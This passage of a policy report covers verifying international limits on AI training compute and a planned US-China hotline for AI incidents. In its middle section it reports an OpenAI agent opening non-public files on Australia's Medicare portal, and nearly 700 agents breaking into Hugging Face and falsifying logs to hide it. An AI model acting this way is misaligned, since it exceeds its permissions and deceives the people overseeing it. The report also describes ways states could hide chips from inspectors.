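With k = 29,000, N = 1,000,000 and n = 100, this gives about 95 per cent. The calculation assumes that every chip keeps accurate records or shows signs of tampering, and that the developer can't predict which chips the inspectors will choose. Only records from the second half of the run, the last 50 days, would prove a violation, because the first half stays within the limit. This barely changes the result, because if each chip makes a record every ten days on average, more than 99 per cent of the chips would make at least one in that time.

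| What the developer does | Declared chips in the run | Chance that a check of 100 finds one |
|---|---|---|
| Uses only declared chips | 29,000 | 95% |
| Hides half the chips | 14,500 | 77% |
| Needs a tenth of the computing, thanks to better algorithms | 2,900 | 25% |
| Hides all the chips | 0 | 0% |

Training more slowly would help the developer little if inspectors kept checking chips at the same rate. Over a year, it would need only 7,900 chips, and a single check of 100 would have a 55 per cent chance of finding one of them. But the inspectors would examine 365 chips over that year, which would again give them about a 95 per cent chance.

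The method also works on a global scale. Finding the same run among all 20.2 million chips would take about 2,100 checks if all the chips were equally fast. Shavit estimated that in a harder case, finding a run of about 10²⁵ operations among ten million chips, inspectors would have to examine 232,000 chips a year. That would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

The check does not cover undeclared chips, however many inspectors there are. Koopmanschap and Barten think a million or so chips may remain unaccounted for, which would be enough for more than 30 such runs. A state could also split a hidden 40 MW project among ten 4 MW sites, each too small for satellites to find reliably.

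Checking gets harder every year because better algorithms allow hidden projects to be smaller. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a halt to superintelligence development that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor groups of chips as small as 16 H100s. The ban would be easier to enforce on declared chips than on hidden ones, since 16 H100s fit in a small room. Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement could keep a given level of AI out of reach forever. They see verification mainly as a way to understand the most advanced systems and prepare defences before others can build similar systems.

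### Sensors, network links and sealed modules

Inspectors can also monitor chips from outside, without relying on the chips' own records. Power sensors can show whether a data centre is doing more work than it has declared. If the owner claims that its chips are only answering customers' questions, they shouldn't draw power in the pattern of a training run. In an early experiment, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) recorded the electric current in an Nvidia H200 during training, ordinary use, non-AI work, and training hidden inside work declared as ordinary use.

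A full data centre would be much harder to monitor, because small measurement errors add up. If the sensors can't detect undeclared work below 3 per cent of the total, a country with a million declared chips could hide the work of 30,000, which is enough for the entire run in the example.

Network recorders copy some of the data that chips exchange, so that inspectors can compare it with the declared work. Baker and colleagues warn that recording all of this data would require engineers to redesign the equipment that connects the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a simpler design that records only the data passing between a data centre and the outside world. This would give inspectors evidence of what the data centre was doing, but it isn't designed to detect undeclared chips.

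Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, are the most ambitious proposal. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025) describes a sealed box that holds an AI chip and a small supervising processor. The processor monitors the chip's instructions and data, proves compliance to inspectors, and can block forbidden work. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned a study setting out the idea, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025). Manufacturers could build the system into new chips or add it to existing ones, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025).

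A FlexHEG would be more useful than a location check because it could enforce limits on what the chip does, wherever it is. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists hardware enforcement among the tools that don't yet meet the standard an agreement would need. Similar security features also have a poor record. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student with a laptop who broke one of Intel's security chips in 2020. If such a flaw turned up in four million H100 AI chips, replacing them at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

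Tamper-evident hardware is more realistic in the near term than hardware that prevents tampering, because opening a chip only has to leave damage that an inspector can see. A state that tampered with 29,000 chips would risk detection if a random check included any one of them.

### People who know about a violation

A large AI project involves many people who could expose it. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. They propose giving employees regular private meetings with inspectors, along with anonymity and financial rewards for reporting violations. Inspectors could also interview staff separately and compare their accounts.

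If each of 287 people independently had a 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one would do so would be 94 per cent. For a group of 20, it would be only 18 per cent. A state would also choose its most loyal people and watch them closely. In an authoritarian country, talking to a foreign inspector could be dangerous even if a treaty allowed it. AI could also reduce the number of people needed for such a project, though someone would still have to build and maintain the data centre.

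Whistleblower programmes and interviews are still among the best places to start, because they don't need new chips and could uncover hidden sites as well as false records. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight earlier proposals, including Wasil and colleagues' 2024 paper *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements*, and found that five included protection for whistleblowers and seven included on-site inspectors.

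### Inspecting without stealing or sabotaging

An inspector who can see enough to prove a violation may also see enough to steal valuable secrets. For example, an American developer that followed the draft SL5 standard would be very unlikely to let Chinese inspectors near its best models. Network recorders create a similar conflict, because they are useful only if inspectors can read the traffic between chips, which developers encrypt to protect it from thieves.

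Some proposals limit what inspectors learn. Shavit would let a developer remove the storage from a server and send the rest to a neutral site, so that no foreign inspector enters the data centre. Baker and colleagues suggest running sensitive tests in a jointly guarded computer room. The inspecting state would supply and protect the computers so that it could trust the results, while the inspected state would control what leaves the room, allowing out little more than "pass" or "fail".

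A small part of this already works. The UK AI Security Institute has run confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that develops privacy software. But all three wanted the pilot to succeed. A test between rival governments would also have to withstand attacks by their intelligence services.

A register of data centres would also be a list of targets, which seems a more serious risk now that Iran's drones have hit Amazon's buildings. But Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. The largest data centres are visible from space, so declaring them reveals little. A list of smaller or deliberately concealed sites, which inspectors most need to know about, would be more sensitive.

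Devices that can disable chips are more dangerous. Under one proposal, called offline licensing, a chip slows down or stops unless it regularly receives a new digital licence. Someone could steal the key used to sign the licences and keep forbidden projects running, or block the licences and shut down a rival's AI industry, along with the hospitals and banks that depended on it.

Requiring several governments to approve each decision doesn't fully solve this. If all of them must agree to renew a licence, any one can shut down the others' chips by refusing. But if all must agree to a shutdown, a state that breaks the rules can veto its own punishment.

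Baker and colleagues describe a compromise in which each state issues licences for its own chips, and the other can see how many are running but can't turn them off. An agreement would then need another way to punish cheating, such as sanctions. Even so, the United States and China are much more likely to accept a device that can report a violation than one that lets a rival switch off their data centres.

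## What can governments do together when an AI incident crosses borders?

A government that finds a foreign AI agent in its files needs an explanation within hours, but inspections take months to arrange. Nuclear powers set up hotlines during the Cold War to communicate quickly in emergencies. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to create a similar channel for AI incidents, three months after an American company's agent got into an Australian government website.

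### An American agent in Australia's health portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of the intrusion in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, at least ten weeks after it happened. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites the breach as an example of the danger from autonomous agents. No public evidence suggests that the US government ordered it, and Australia, as a close American ally, had little reason to suspect the US of spying on its patients.

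A rival would have had more reason for suspicion. If the agent had instead opened files at China's state health insurer, Chinese investigators might have traced the requests to a company that supplies the Pentagon. Health records are useful to spies, who can search them for people with something to hide. When hackers stole the records of nearly 80 million people from the American health insurer Anthem in 2015, many Americans suspected Chinese intelligence.

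The agent's own behaviour could have added to the suspicion. Nearly 700 OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise in July and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report that VOA cites. To the victim, this looks the same as a spy trying to hide an intrusion.

A phone call in June might have made things worse, because OpenAI didn't yet know about the intrusion and American officials could have denied in good faith that any American company was involved. By September that denial would have looked like a lie. The officials would have done better to say that they didn't know, order developers to keep their logs, and promise an answer by a fixed date.

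With those logs, governments could have used a channel to establish which company ran the agent, what instructions it had, which files it copied and whether it had stopped. They still could not have proved that no intelligence service saw the files afterwards.

### What a hotline is for

| Use | Nuclear or naval precedent | What it could mean in the Chinese version of the Medicare case |
|---|---|---|
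| Notification | A 1971 US-Soviet agreement requires each side to report at once an accident that might set off a nuclear weapon | The US reports the intrusion before China finds it |
| Clarification | In 1967 the US told Moscow that its aircraft in the Mediterranean were only going to help an American ship under attack | China asks whose agent it was and what it was told to do |
| Request for help | In 2005 Russia asked for foreign help with a trapped mini-submarine, and a British team freed the crew of seven | China asks the US to have the agent stopped and its logs kept |
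| Restraint | The 1971 agreement also tells both sides to avoid actions that the other could misread during an unexplained nuclear incident | China closes the breach but delays any retaliation |

Governments first have to decide which incidents are serious enough to report. The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that a likely trigger for a report is an agent getting into websites in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Medicare intrusion would fit Triolo's description but probably wasn't harmful enough to fit Chan's.

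It seems better for governments' technical staff to contact each other even about minor incidents, because an intrusion that did little harm can still look like espionage. Only the gravest cases need to reach national leaders. Melanie Sisson of Brookings counts any incident that affects nuclear command systems among the gravest.

Neither government can report what its own companies haven't told it. Triolo therefore says both countries would first need to require major AI companies to report serious incidents to their own governments. In the United States, the Super Intelligence Force is due to recommend rules on breach reporting early in 2027. Such rules would have shortened the Australian government's wait after August, but they could not have made OpenAI notice the intrusion in June.

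### What the United States and China agreed

During President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to hold official talks on AI, the South China Morning Post (2026) reported. The incident channel resulted from Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September.

The official accounts of that visit are very short. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announces a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026", and a channel for "SI incidents". China's list of results, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), calls these the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents", and gives the date of the next exchange as "in November".

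The White House also said that both leaders agreed to use the term "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry said only that it respects the American choice, according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). This is probably harmless, since Washington also uses the new term for today's AI. But neither text defines an incident, and a government that wanted to avoid reporting one could argue that an ordinary AI agent is not a superintelligence.

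Both governments promised to set up the channel, but neither text gives a date or specifies what information they would have to share. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that public statements didn't specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Outsiders can therefore check whether the channel opens, but not whether either side uses it honestly.

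Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks for the United States, said a week earlier that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reported that he had earlier suggested discussing uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups.

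### Did they talk in November?

Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but there seems to be no public record of a separate session of the dialogue by early December. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said their countries should communicate more about AI's security risks and keep AI under human control.

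Whether that counts as the promised exchange depends on what was promised. In September, The Korea Times interpreted the White House as referring to the leaders' own meeting. If so, the exchange took place. But the meeting lasted only an hour and also covered trade, farming, Iran and energy, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. That left little time to discuss details such as who would answer the phone.

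China's commerce ministry counts an earlier conversation between Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, during trade talks in New York, as the first AI dialogue, according to *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* on the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻. The two men also negotiate over tariffs, which gives the AI talks senior attention but means a trade dispute could easily interrupt them.

### Promises about human control of weapons

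In November 2024, Chinese President Xi Jinping and US President Joe Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement is a political promise rather than a treaty. It covers only that decision, so AI could still analyse radar data or recommend a response. Neither country lets the other inspect its command systems, so neither can check whether the other is keeping the promise.

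Bessent described a much broader understanding after the Shenzhen meeting. He told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", as quoted in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. The agreement did not appear in any written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Without a text, the two armed forces may define a "major" action differently.

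Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless clear limits reserve certain decisions for people. An officer with ten seconds to approve a strike is formally involved in the decision but adds little protection against a mistake.

### Allies and the United Nations

The Five Country Ministerial brings together the security ministers of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. It issued its latest communiqué in August 2026, before Australia learned of the Medicare intrusion. Such a communiqué states what the ministers intend to do, but it creates no legal duty and no inspectors check whether they do it. The five countries can help one another quickly because their intelligence agencies work together every day. But that cooperation could not help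 Australia while only people at OpenAI knew of the intrusion.

The UN's voluntary norms for state conduct in cyberspace cover China. A group of government experts agreed on the 11 norms in 2015, and the General Assembly called on all members to be guided by them. Under these norms, a state should not damage another's critical infrastructure in breach of international law or knowingly let others use its territory for wrongful acts. It should also respond to reasonable requests for help when someone attacks another state's critical infrastructure, and consider all the relevant information, including the difficulty of attribution, before deciding who was responsible.

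These norms predate AI agents but fit the Medicare case well. Under them, Australia should examine the evidence before accusing the US government, and the US government should help if Australia asks. But no UN body checks whether states comply. Since 2024, the UN has also kept a directory of national contacts for cyber incidents. Governments can use it to reach each other, but the country contacted doesn't have to give a useful answer.

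The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue on AI are even less suited to emergencies, and both deal only with non-military AI. China's foreign ministry said it wants the UN to have a central role in governing AI, Yeni Şafak reported. But Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation", VOA reported, so these bodies are unlikely to get stronger powers soon.

### How earlier hotlines have performed

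The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after messages in the Cuban missile crisis had taken hours to arrive. During the 1967 Arab-Israeli war, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, and American carriers launched planes to help it. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow why the planes were flying, so that Soviet leaders wouldn't think the United States had joined the war.

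American calls to China have often gone unanswered. After an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided in April 2001, American diplomats spent hours trying to reach senior Chinese officials. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In both cases the equipment worked, but China did not want to talk.

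China has also suspended regular military talks in protest. According to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*, it broke off meetings under a 1998 agreement on safety at sea in August 2022, after the American politician Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in April 2024. The talks stopped when Chinese forces were holding large exercises around Taiwan and an accident was more likely.

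Relations between the two militaries have improved since. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reported that officials held crisis-communication talks in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026 and met in Shanghai later that month to discuss safety at sea. In September the two militaries had agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". They were still working on an accident-prevention memorandum in November, partly because American officials disagreed with one another, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

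Some warnings come late or get lost. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan and took two days to admit it. The missile was unarmed and Pakistan did not retaliate, but it complained that India had not notified it immediately. In January 1995 Norway warned Russia about a scientific rocket launch, but the message never reached the Russian radar crews. They thought the rocket might be a missile attack, and an aide brought President Yeltsin the briefcase used to order a nuclear strike. A Chinese official who answers an AI hotline would also have to get the warning to the people deciding whether to retaliate.

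The closest precedent for handling AI incidents between governments is a communication channel for cyber incidents that the United States and Russia created in 2013. The Obama administration used it in October 2016 to warn Russia against interfering in the presidential election, and American officials described the reply as noncommittal. The United States could deliver a threat through the channel but could not use it to make Russia tell the truth about its hackers.

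### Protection against mistakes or cover for spies?

The case for an AI channel between Washington and Beijing doesn't require them to trust each other, because a government that wants to avoid a war has a reason to explain an accident even if it is hiding other things. Hendrycks and colleagues also want rivals to communicate, though their proposal relies on the threat of sabotage. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at a panel reported by VOA that talks could build some confidence and help both governments understand the risks, even while they compete. Other former officials argue that talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and weaknesses, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Talks could also reveal American weaknesses to Beijing.

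Sceptics can answer that a channel without verification gives a dishonest government an official way to lie. If China caught American AI agents copying its research, Washington could blame a faulty test and ask for two weeks to investigate. American spies might use that time to finish their work elsewhere. By asking about the incident, China would also reveal which intrusions it had noticed. Tools that check chips and training runs would help little, because they can't show why an agent entered a particular computer.

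A government's claim that an intrusion was an accident is more credible if it comes before the other side notices the intrusion. Suppose China believes that 80 per cent of intrusions from American AI companies are espionage and 20 per cent are accidents. Suppose also that, before China notices the intrusions, the United States reports 60 per cent of real accidents and falsely reports 5 per cent of espionage as accidents. Such a report then raises the probability that an intrusion was an accident from 20 to 75 per cent.

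If China found the intrusion first, the United States would call it an accident in perhaps 90 per cent of real accidents and 80 per cent of spying cases, so the claim would raise the probability of an accident only to 22 per cent. These figures are invented, but the claim should be weaker evidence here than when the United States reports the intrusion first. A spy who reports his own break-in will probably lose his access, whereas one who has already been caught loses nothing by lying.

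The sceptics' objection is therefore much stronger against a promise of restraint than against early notification. China could check an American explanation by asking for the times, server addresses and files involved and comparing them with its own logs. If the American list left out files that the agent had opened, either the company didn't know what its agent had done or someone was lying. A delay in retaliation should be short and should never stop the victim from shutting out the intruder.

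Secrecy may be the hardest practical problem. A useful report could reveal how an unreleased model got past the other country's defences, and that country could then copy the method. Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful when tensions rise, but that its survival depends on how well it protects sensitive information. The two governments could start with cases like the Medicare one, where the victim mainly needs to know which files the agent opened and whether it has stopped.
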